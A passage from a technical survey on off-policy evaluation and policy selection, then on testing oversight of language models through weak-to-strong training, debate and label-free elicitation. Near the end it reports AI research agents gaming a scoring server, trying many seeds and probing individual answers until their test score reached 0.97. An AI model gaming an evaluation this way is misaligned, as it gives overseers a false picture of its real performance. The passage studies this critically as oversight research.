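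This lets the company combine the beginning of one trip with the end of another. Suppose both turns at each junction lead to the same next junction and differ only in how long they take. Then 1,000 random trips contain about 500 examples of the new policy's turn at every junction, which is plenty to estimate the policy's total time, even though probably none of the trips matches all 20 turns. The method assumes that the log covers the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take there, and that the regression can fit the values at every step. If an estimate for a late step is too high, the estimates for earlier steps are fitted to values that include the error.

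Doubly robust estimation combines a prediction with a weighted correction. For a single decision in context x, with a predictor g of the reward, Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, give each logged decision the score

Σₐ π(a|x) g(x, a) + w × (r − g(x, A))

where A is the logged action, r is the logged reward and w is the importance weight of A. Suppose the old policy took the new policy's route a quarter of the time, and g predicts that 60% of parcels on that route arrive on time, when the true figure is 70%. A logged trip by another route scores 0.6. A trip by this route scores 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 if it was on time and 0.6 − 4 × 0.6 = −1.8 if it was late. The average is 0.7, so the correction removes the predictor's error.

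If the logging probabilities are right, the predictor may be wrong, and if the predictor is right, the probabilities may be wrong. For a trajectory, the same correction applies at every step, working backwards:

Vₜ = Σₐ π(a|sₜ) q(sₜ, a) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − q(sₜ, aₜ))

where ρₜ is the ratio for step t alone and γ is the discount factor. The ratios still multiply along the trajectory, so a poor q brings back the large variance of importance sampling.

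*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) shows how useful the second safeguard can be. Its benchmark covers single decisions, such as which customers should get an offer. When Li replaced the exact logging probabilities with estimates, the share of test conditions in which importance weighting failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The logs were simulated and no weight could exceed 50, so evaluation on real logs may be harder.

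### Which reward is in the log?

All three formulas contain r. If r is the output of a learned reward instead of a record of what happened, the methods estimate how well the policy would do at the learned reward. The total error then has two parts:

true value − estimate = (true value − value under the learned reward) + (value under the learned reward − estimate)

Off-policy evaluation can shrink only the second bracket. Reward model B scored summaries with invented quotations 3 points above ordinary ones. A perfect evaluator using B's scores would correctly estimate an average of about 2.9 for the policy that invents quotations in 96% of its summaries, and about 0 for one that doesn't invent them. The team would then release the first policy. The team can still use such an estimate to check whether training raised the learned reward, but not whether that reward is right.

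Off-policy evaluation methods are more useful when someone has recorded true outcomes for past policies. A hospital may know which patients recovered under earlier treatment rules, and a warehouse may know which parcels its old robots dropped. A publisher that had fact-checked every summary from its old model could use the error counts to evaluate a new one. If the record consists of people's ratings instead, the methods estimate how people would rate a new policy, so they miss any problems the raters miss.

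Recorded outcomes can also correct for an expert's mistakes, such as the demonstrator's false belief that the door was locked. Logged travel times would show that the door is quicker if some trips went through it. But this demonstrator never used the door, so the importance weight for using it has a zero in the denominator, and fitted Q evaluation would have to extrapolate.

### Choosing among trained policies

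*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of selecting policies from logged data. In its proposed workflow, a team trains policies with different settings, scores each one using the log, and runs only the top few in the real environment.

Their tasks were all simulated, and ranged from simple control problems to a robot arm putting a block in a box and a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom navigating by camera images. For each task they trained 256 policies with three algorithms: behavioural cloning, critic-regularised regression and D4PG. Behavioural cloning copies the logged actions. Critic-regularised regression does too, but favours those with high estimated value. D4PG takes the actions with the highest estimated value, however far they are from the log. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to find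 its true value.

The score that worked best was the average estimated value at the starting states. The value functions learned in training overestimated performance on every task. In extreme cases on the humanoid tasks, they made D4PG's policies look the best when they were the worst. Refitting the values with fitted Q evaluation greatly reduced the overestimation. The rank correlation between estimated and true value was then above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that stay close to the logged data. The correlation remained low on the humanoid tasks for D4PG and for all three algorithms combined.

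Paine and colleagues also measured regret when a team can run its top five policies and keep the best. For the two cautious algorithms, regret was often close to zero and usually far below that of the median policy. An alternative score, which compares values on successful trajectories with values on all trajectories, did worse even though the researchers used the results to choose its success threshold.

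Choosing the best policy doesn't always require accurate value estimates, since an error shared by every candidate leaves the choice unchanged. The overestimation on the humanoid tasks harmed selection because it was largest for one algorithm. Selection also requires less precision for policies that are clearly bad. If a policy clearly crashes on most trips, it doesn't matter to the choice whether its value is 3 or 8, but an evaluator's average error still depends on how precisely it estimates that value.

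A later test by Liu and colleagues was much less encouraging. They took a million transitions from logs of an agent learning the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They used half to train candidate policies with conservative Q-learning, which penalises high value estimates for actions outside the log, and the other half to choose between those policies. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently beat a random choice.

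Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. The Atari candidates came from a single algorithm and varied only in training length and penalty strength, so they may have been harder to separate. The logs may also have covered them poorly, because nobody collected the data with these candidates in mind. Fitted Q evaluation gave quite different results across random seeds. A team can't easily tell from its log which study its problem resembles.

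### The evaluator has settings of its own

Using fitted Q evaluation requires choosing a type of regression, a network size, a learning rate and a training length. Paine and colleagues used the default settings of an existing implementation and left open how to tune them. Zhang and Jiang call this a "chicken-and-egg situation", because a team must tune the evaluator before using it to tune the policy (*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Miyaguchi sees no reason to expect tuning the evaluator to be easier than tuning the policy (*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, 2022).

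The settings of fitted Q evaluation can determine how good its top-ranked policies are. Zitovsky and colleagues measured the average value of the three policies it ranked highest. On the bicycle problem, the average was 0.24 with one setting of the regression and 0.88 with another. On the health problem, it was 0 with a strong penalty on complexity and 0.98 with none. In three of the four cases, the evaluator's top-ranked training algorithm was the same as its own.

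This regress doesn't arise for single decisions, because the log contains the reward that the predictor is trained to predict. A team can therefore tune the predictor on held-out rewards with importance weights. A smaller problem remains, because Jain and colleagues find that the best setting for a predictor trained on part of the log may not be the best after refitting on all of it. Their correction estimates the error of the full-data predictor without holding out any data, though their proofs assume normally distributed contexts and an old policy that ignored the context.

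When a task takes several steps, the log doesn't contain the long-run value of following the new policy. An estimate of that value can instead be scored by its one-step error, which is the estimated value of a state minus the sum of the reward and the estimated value of the next state. However, the average squared error on held-out data can be lower for a wrong estimate than for the correct one.

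Suppose a delivery depends on a lift that works half the time. If the lift works, the parcel arrives on time and earns 100; otherwise it earns 0. The correct values are 50 at the depot, 100 once the robot finds the lift working, and 0 once it finds it broken. A faulty evaluator gives 50, 75 and 25. With the correct values, the first step always has an error of plus or minus 50, because the robot finds out whether the lift works, and the second step has no error. The mean squared error is (2,500 + 0)/2 = 1,250. With the faulty values, every step has an error of plus or minus 25, so the mean squared error is 625. The faulty evaluator has the lower error, and more data would only make the team more confident in it.

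### The dispute over Bellman errors

The remedy is to average before squaring. The Bellman error of a value function is

q(s, a) − E[r + γq(s′, π(s′))]

where E is the average over everything that could happen next. Only the correct value function has a Bellman error of zero everywhere. In the lift example, the mean squared Bellman error is 0 for the correct values and 312.5 for the faulty ones. Unfortunately, the average requires many visits to the same state, and a log of camera images may never contain the same state twice.

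Zitovsky and colleagues therefore estimate the average by regression, in a method they call Supervised Bellman Validation. They apply it to candidates that each consist of a value function and the policy of taking the action it rates highest:

1. Split the logged trajectories into training and validation sets, and train the candidates on the training set.
2. For each candidate and each logged transition, compute the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
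3. Fit a separate regression that predicts this number from the current state and action.
4. On the validation set, measure the mean squared difference between the candidate's values and the regression's predictions. Choose the candidate with the smallest difference.

The regression in step 3 also has settings, but a team can tune them by ordinary held-out error because the numbers to predict stay fixed for each candidate. The team therefore doesn't need another evaluation method with its own settings to tune.

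The experiments tested the method on four Atari games, with 100 candidates per dataset. In the table, 0% means a validator's top five candidates were the five worst, and 100% means they were the five best. Fitted Q evaluation took so much computation that its figures come from one dataset per game, while the other validators' figures are averages over three.

| Validator | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
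|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared one-step error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |

The method clearly beat the others on three games, but it took almost a week per dataset on six high-end processors. It also works only when the list of possible actions is limited.

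Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, had argued that Bellman errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of a value function. Part of their case is a simple identity:

Bellman error = value error now − γ × average value error at the next step

Errors in the same direction therefore cancel. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. A value function that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, although it is a hundred times more accurate.

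Their other objection is that a function can have no Bellman error on incomplete data and still give the wrong values. Suppose every reward is zero and the log contains a single transition, from state X to state Y. A function that assigns 500 to X and 500/γ to Y has no Bellman error on the log, though both values should be zero. The log has no transition out of Y, so nothing in it contradicts Y's value. In their experiments, functions trained to minimise Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than those trained by fitted Q evaluation but larger value errors, even when the target policy itself had collected the data.

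A value function that is 100 too high everywhere still ranks the actions in each state correctly, so the policy that follows it loses nothing. The error would do harm if a team compared the estimated values of two policies and only one estimate had it. Choosing by Bellman error can also reject a good policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a value function 100 times larger than the optimal one. Its policy is optimal, but its Bellman error is so large that a slightly noisy copy of the optimal function would score better and be chosen instead.

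The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that a small Bellman error guarantees a good policy if the log covers all states and actions, but they warn that the error is uninformative when it is large for every candidate. In a toy problem, among the candidates with large errors, the policy with the smallest error had a return of 0.185, while the best policy had a return of 0.953. After they added candidates with low errors, the policies ranked highest by Bellman error were all close to optimal. Their Atari results also got worse when they kept only the shallower networks, which all had large errors.

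Liu and colleagues state the condition as a bound. If policies run for H steps, and neither the candidates nor the optimal policy visit anything more than C times as often as the log does, then

regret ≤ 2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

Here ε_est is the error in estimating Bellman errors, and ε_sub is the Bellman error of the best candidate. More data reduces ε_est but not ε_sub, and a team usually can't check whether ε_sub is small. In the Breakout experiment, when all the candidates were at an early stage of training, the method favoured those with the least training. Liu and colleagues think this happened because those candidates' values were still close to zero, which keeps Bellman errors small.

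The paper's version fits the regression to the Bellman error instead of to the target in step 3. A good candidate's errors are near zero everywhere, which is easy to learn, and the change reduced the data needed on two classic control problems. The most dependable procedure there used fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies, which removed most of the bad ones, and then used the Bellman error to choose among them.

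Miyaguchi avoids squared Bellman errors by comparing the evaluator's possible settings with one another. The prediction targets are fixed at each backward step of fitted Q evaluation, so the method measures how far a setting's prediction loss exceeds the lowest loss among the available settings. Noise in the outcomes raises both losses equally, so it cancels in the difference. A setting's score is the sum of these differences over all steps. The method has no settings of its own, and its error bound depends on how good the best available setting is. However, each setting must be fitted to every other setting's targets, so the number of regressions grows with the square of the number of settings.

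### Tournaments between value functions

Zhang and Jiang avoid the extra regression by letting the candidates define how to average. They adapt an algorithm from earlier theoretical work, the batch value-function tournament:

1. Take two candidate value functions and group the logged states and actions so that each function is roughly constant within a group.
2. For each transition, add the reward to the discounted value that the first function gives the next state.
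3. Average these sums within each group, and measure how far the first function's values are from the averages.
4. Repeat with every other candidate as the opponent, and keep the largest distance.
5. Choose the candidate whose largest distance is smallest.

If one of the two functions is correct, all members of a group have nearly the same true value, so averaging them removes noise without mixing good states with bad ones. In the lift example, the groups are the depot, the working lift and the broken lift. The correct function has a distance of 0 and the faulty one has a distance of about 17.7 (√312.5), so the method selects the correct one.

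Zhang and Jiang set the width of the groups automatically, choosing the one that gives the smallest distance. If the groups are so narrow that each contains one transition, the method reduces to the squared one-step error.

On five Atari games, the tournament did about as well with 50,000 transitions as fitted Q evaluation did with a million. It did no better than a random ranking on three simulated robots with continuous actions, because it needs at least one good value function among its candidates and the ones from training were too poor.

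For these robots, the researchers ran fitted Q evaluation on every policy with several settings and used a version of the tournament to choose the best value function for each policy. They then ranked the policies by the chosen values. This did about as well as the best single setting of fitted Q evaluation, which a user couldn't have identified in advance. The value estimates were more accurate than those from any fixed setting, because the tournament could choose a different setting for each policy.

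Later comparisons were less favourable to the tournament. Liu and colleagues found that it performed much like the squared one-step error on their control problems, probably because its groups had become too narrow. Zitovsky and colleagues found the tournament less robust than their own method in limited tests.

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) replaces the groups with multiplication. The one-step error of a correct value function averages zero in every state, so its product with any function of the state and action also averages zero. The method, LSTD-Tournament, uses the candidates themselves as multipliers. The score of candidate i is the largest value, over all candidates j, of

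|average of qⱼ(s, a) × (qᵢ(s, a) − r − γqᵢ(s′, π(s′)))|

and the lowest score wins. Because nothing squares the one-step error, luck averages out. In the lift example the correct function scores 0 and the faulty one 625. The guarantee behind the method weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as they often are when they differ by one small change in a setting.

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address this by multiplying with the difference between two candidates, h = qᵢ − qⱼ. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's own error. The faulty function is 25 too high when the lift is broken and 25 too low when it works, so its one-step errors there are +25 and −25. Multiplying each by the matching value error gives +625 both times, and the two cannot cancel. The team doesn't know the value error, but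 if qⱼ is close to correct, h is close to it. The score against each opponent is

|average of h × (qᵢ − r − γqᵢ′)| − ¼ |average of h × (h − γh′)|

where a prime marks the value at the next state. The second term limits how much a bad opponent can raise a good candidate's score. The worst score over all opponents counts, and it is 0 for the correct function and about 234 for the faulty one.

The comparison used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DeepOPE, a set of policies for four simulated robots. Each method chose one value function from 15 on Hopper or 60 on DeepOPE, and the table gives the average absolute error in the resulting estimate of the policy's value. The Hopper errors are in units of reward, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policy values.

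| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences as multipliers | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

All the tournaments clearly beat the squared one-step error. But the DeepOPE errors are very large, given that someone who knew the range of policy values could always guess its midpoint and never be off by more than 0.5. The candidates may contribute as much to these errors as the selectors do, since no selector can do better than the best candidate. The experiment measured errors in value, so it doesn't show how often a team would have picked the wrong policy.

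The new method's guarantee requires a condition on how the log relates to the target policy, and this condition can fail when the policy acts differently from the logged behaviour. A second version removes the condition by weighting the data towards the states that the target policy would visit. This reintroduces some tuning, because van der Laan and colleagues discard candidate weights with a small effective sample size, cap the rest at 50 and then shrink them by an adjustable amount. With logs designed to overlap with every target policy, the weighted version had the lower average error.

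### Is choosing easier than estimating?

If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the estimates can overstate the chosen policy's value by at most ε and understate the best policy's value by at most ε. Accurate evaluation is therefore enough for good selection. A team only wants to know which policy is best, so this accuracy might seem unnecessary.

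Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case selection needs about as much data as evaluation. The proof turns any reliable selector into an evaluator. Suppose a policy's value lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and a selector always picks a policy within 1 point of the best:

1. Add a choice at the start of the task. The robot can take a sure reward of 50 and stop, or enter the original task.
2. Give the selector two candidates. One takes the sure reward, and the other enters the task and follows the policy.
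3. If the selector picks the sure reward, the policy is worth at most 51. If it picks the policy, the policy is worth at least 49.
4. Move the sure reward to the middle of the remaining range, 25 or 75, and ask again.

After seven questions the range is less than 1 point wide, and its midpoint is within 1.5 points of the policy's value. The team doesn't need to log any new trips, because it knows the consequences of the added choice and can write those records itself. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is at least 93%. A selector therefore can't need much less data than every evaluator, because this procedure turns any selector into an evaluator.

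Off-policy evaluation can be extremely hard. Liu and colleagues describe a task in which one action at each step leads onwards and all others lead to a dead end with no reward. The action that leads onwards is the one the logging policy was least likely to take, and the only reward comes at the end. Fitted Q evaluation can't combine parts of different trajectories here, because only trajectories with every earlier action correct reach the later steps. With A actions and H steps, any reliable selection method needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. For two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 52 million.

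By the theorem, hard cases exist for every old policy, but a particular team may not face one. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even when their shared value is impossible to estimate. Selection is also feasible when the log covers what every candidate would do and the regression can fit their values. The data required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so comparing more of them takes little extra data.

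The proof also allows any policy, whereas a team tuning hyperparameters compares policies that it trained on the same log. Paine and colleagues suggest that a selector might exploit this known relationship, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Their results with the two cautious algorithms fit the idea, since the log best covers policies that stay close to the logged behaviour. But a team that considers only such policies will miss any large improvement that requires departing far from that behaviour.

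## How can oversight of language models be validated without known answers?

Off-policy evaluation needs a log of true outcomes, and for some uses of language models nobody could produce one. Suppose a company wants ordinary staff to supervise a model that judges whether long programs contain security flaws. If nobody can tell whether the model's verdicts are right, the company can't measure how well the supervision works.

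Researchers test oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know. They hide these answers from the overseer and use them only to score the result.

### Hiding the answers

For the company, the test would go like this:

1. Collect programs that specialists have already examined, some with flaws and some without.
2. Hide the specialists' findings from the staff and the model.
3. Let the staff supervise the model, which includes choosing its settings and deciding when to stop training.
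4. Compare the model's final verdicts with the findings.

Step 4 is only for grading a finished method. If the company sees the score, rewrites the staff's instructions and scores the method again, it is doing oracle selection. To avoid this, the company can develop the method on one collection of programs and score it once on another.

Using the hidden answers to choose between two candidates leaks at most one bit of information, but even that can matter. If the candidates give opposite verdicts on every program and one is right 90% of the time, the choice determines whether accuracy is 90% or 10%. Some methods for reading a model's knowledge produce two opposite candidates like these without determining which is right.

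### A strong student with a weak teacher

The best-known test of this kind uses a small language model in place of the human overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new questions, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the large model on the true labels to measure the ceiling, which is its performance with perfect supervision.

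Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 68%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 8/20, or 40%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse. Only an experimenter who has the true answers can compute it, since all three accuracies are measured against them.

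The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half of the gap, but on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model has already learned a lot about these tasks in its original training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do.

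However, the student is training to reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This makes held-out weak labels a poor validator. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the teacher is right on 60% of them:

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 60% |
| Copies 90% of the right labels and 65% of the wrong ones | 80% | 68% |
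| Is 80% accurate, with mistakes unrelated to the teacher's | 56% | 80% |

Validation on weak labels would rank these students in exactly the wrong order. It can still detect a student that has learned nothing, because that student would agree with the teacher about half the time.

Burns and colleagues measured how much better validation could improve results. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. They write that stopping according to the true labels "does not constitute a valid method". They note that noise in the evaluations may make the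 best point look slightly better than it was.

These 10 points are an oracle gap measured in PGR. With a teacher at 60% accuracy and a ceiling at 80%, they would equal only 2 points of accuracy. The oracle gap also depends on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher. With this term, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR for large gaps between teacher and student, down from about 15. The term also raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

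The reward-modelling results need more caution. Burns and colleagues report that a PGR of 30% to 40% is possible on this task, which would be comparable to their other tasks, but that figure combines an extra round of training on the conversations with using the true labels to decide when to stop training. A user who lacks the true labels could do the extra training but couldn't choose the stopping point this way.

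They also scored their methods against the true labels many times during development, but kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks out of this process. This protects against choosing methods that work only on the development tasks, though it doesn't supply a stopping rule.

Some theory supports stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a simplified student with plentiful data reaches an early point in training where it fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the mislabelled ones. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after this point, sometimes to the teacher's level or below. But in the theory, a student with less data can beat its teacher without stopping early, so a team can't assume that an earlier checkpoint is better.

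### What later studies tune on

Some later work avoids the problem by barely tuning. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the default settings from OpenAI's published code, trained for two passes through the data, and kept their own four settings the same in all experiments, which rules out tuning each task on its true labels. Their method estimates whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If it probably can, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed version of the teacher's label.

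With a teacher of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the results were:

| Task | Teacher | Ordinary student | New method | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 45% | 71% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 18% | 41% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 21% | 45% |

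The improvement on SciQ is 2.5 points of accuracy, which looks large as PGR because the gap there is only 9.6 points wide. If the test had 1,000 questions, an ordinary standard error of about 0.9 points of accuracy would also become about 10 points of PGR.

The method needs true labels from other datasets to learn when the student knows an answer. The choice of dataset made little difference, with accuracy on SciQ between 89.8% and 90.7% for the three tested. Requiring these labels is reasonable because users will usually have some tasks with known answers.

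Without tuning, a method that works well in one setting can fail in another. When Lang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, the student trained with the 2023 confidence term scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%. A team without true labels would have had trouble noticing this failure, because a student that disagrees with a bad teacher could be better or worse than the teacher.

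Unfamiliar data make this more likely. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a teacher trained on clear photographs to label corrupted ones for a stronger student. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. For their own method, which combines several teachers, they chose the learning rate and training length by validation loss on held-out data. In their tests on real shifts, such as photographs from new places, they held out a tenth of the unfamiliar data for this. A user without true labels would have to use weak labels for that tenth, and those would be least reliable where the shift is greatest.

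Other researchers try to remove the teacher's mistakes before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right. Training on the trusted labels often matched training on true ones, but the selection favours easier questions. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, warn that filtering out wrong labels alone can leave a student weak on hard questions. Their two-stage method, which also improves the questions, reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models in mathematics. A user who cares most about hard questions would need to check results on easy and hard questions separately, since an average could hide weak performance on the hard ones.

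A team can also look for a stopping rule that needs no labels. Yuan and colleagues' rule, which is based on how often predictions change, may fail here because a small model's mistakes can follow simple, easily learned patterns. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another rule, checkpoint agreement. Every checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and the team keeps the one that best matches the most common answers. But if a run saves ten checkpoints and the last seven have all learned the teacher's mistakes, those mistakes will be the most common answers, and the rule would choose one of the seven.

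Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict how well a strong student model will perform after training on a weaker teacher's outputs, using the models' internal representations. They measure how much of what the teacher can't represent falls within what the student represents well. A larger overlap means the student will copy more of the teacher's mistakes. In experiments with 150 small networks and 52 language models, this measure correlated strongly with the students' performance, and it needs no labels for the task. It could help a team choose which models to pair, although a correlation across many models doesn't ensure the top-ranked pair is a good one.

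The clearest example of scoring turning into tuning is from 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents could not see the training or test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After a total of 800 hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 on judging which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

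The researchers acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one. Others changed individual answers and checked the score to learn which were right. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tactics only when the limit was around ten for the whole project, because with a higher limit the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

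Users therefore can't predict their own results from the score of 0.97. Tests of two of the agents' ideas on new datasets provide better evidence. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. Even this test allowed hyperparameters to be retuned. When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

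### Non-experts with assistants and debates

Tests with human overseers follow the same plan. In sandwiching, the model is more capable than non-experts in a subject but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the answers at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early oversight experiment. People chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering hard exam questions and questions about stories they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. The method was ordinary conversation, so there was little to tune.

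A newer experiment has a similar design, except that people labelled examples to train a model instead of conversing with it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. The true answers came from the bloggers' own reports. The people were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled for the model. Training on those labels didn't bring out the model's full ability and worked less well than the researchers' label-free method, which reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. The 60% human accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too small to explain its difference from 80%.

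In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had access to a text that the judge couldn't see. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The researchers also optimised the debaters to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and this made the judges more accurate.

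That optimisation is realistic because a team can always observe whether a judge was persuaded, but only the hidden answers could show whether the judge was persuaded of the truth. The judges also lacked information more than ability, and a quotation from the text can supply that information. A debate about a long proof may not help a judge who can't follow the proof. If both debaters overlook the same flaw in a program, the judge's confidence will be misplaced.

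### Eliciting knowledge without labels

If a model already knows the answers, an overseer might not need to give it any. Wen, Ankner and colleagues look for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the model. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, scores a set of labels by

U = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can guess each label from the rest. By itself, it would allow the same label everywhere, since "true" is easy to guess after a hundred other "trues". The second part prevents many such cases by counting violations of simple rules, for example that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The search goes roughly as follows:

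1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U, or occasionally if it doesn't.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the labels.

The accuracy of models trained this way was close to that of models trained on true labels:

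| Task | Label-free method | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Alpaca (which response is better) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

The researchers set α to 50 at first and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels. They did this without looking at validation data, so a user could do the same. Other design choices drew on trials. For example, they found that starting with no labels gave nearly random performance, which they could not have known without true answers.

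The comparison also gave an advantage to an older method, contrast-consistent search. That method makes two versions of each statement, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used the true answers to choose the better end, and also to choose the best layer of the network. Even so, its accuracy on the three tasks was 67%, 63% and 53%.

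A user could choose the end of the direction that agrees more often with a weak teacher, as one of the automated researchers' methods did. This is enough if the teacher is better than chance on those questions and the direction tracks the truth.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on label-free comparisons. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety but worse results on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with that model and may miss faults that the two reward models share.

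The method works only for concepts that are natural to the model. When the researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the unlabelled poems could reveal that preference. It is more worrying when the data suggest a different concept that looks just as plausible as the intended one.

### Are the tests too easy?

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test unsupervised elicitation methods on unrealistically helpful datasets. In these datasets, the true answers are the most prominent pattern, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. Balancing the examples itself requires true labels. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one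 at a time and tested both label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labelled examples.

The researchers first tested the methods with distractions added. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

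The methods next had to distinguish safe from malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that every safe sequence ranks above every malicious one. Only one method, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion one. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance, though. On the mathematics problems, two label-free methods did as well or better when all their training examples were wrong.

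A final test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should have high confidence on the mathematics problems and low confidence on the opinions, but the confidence of all the methods was nearly as high on the opinions.

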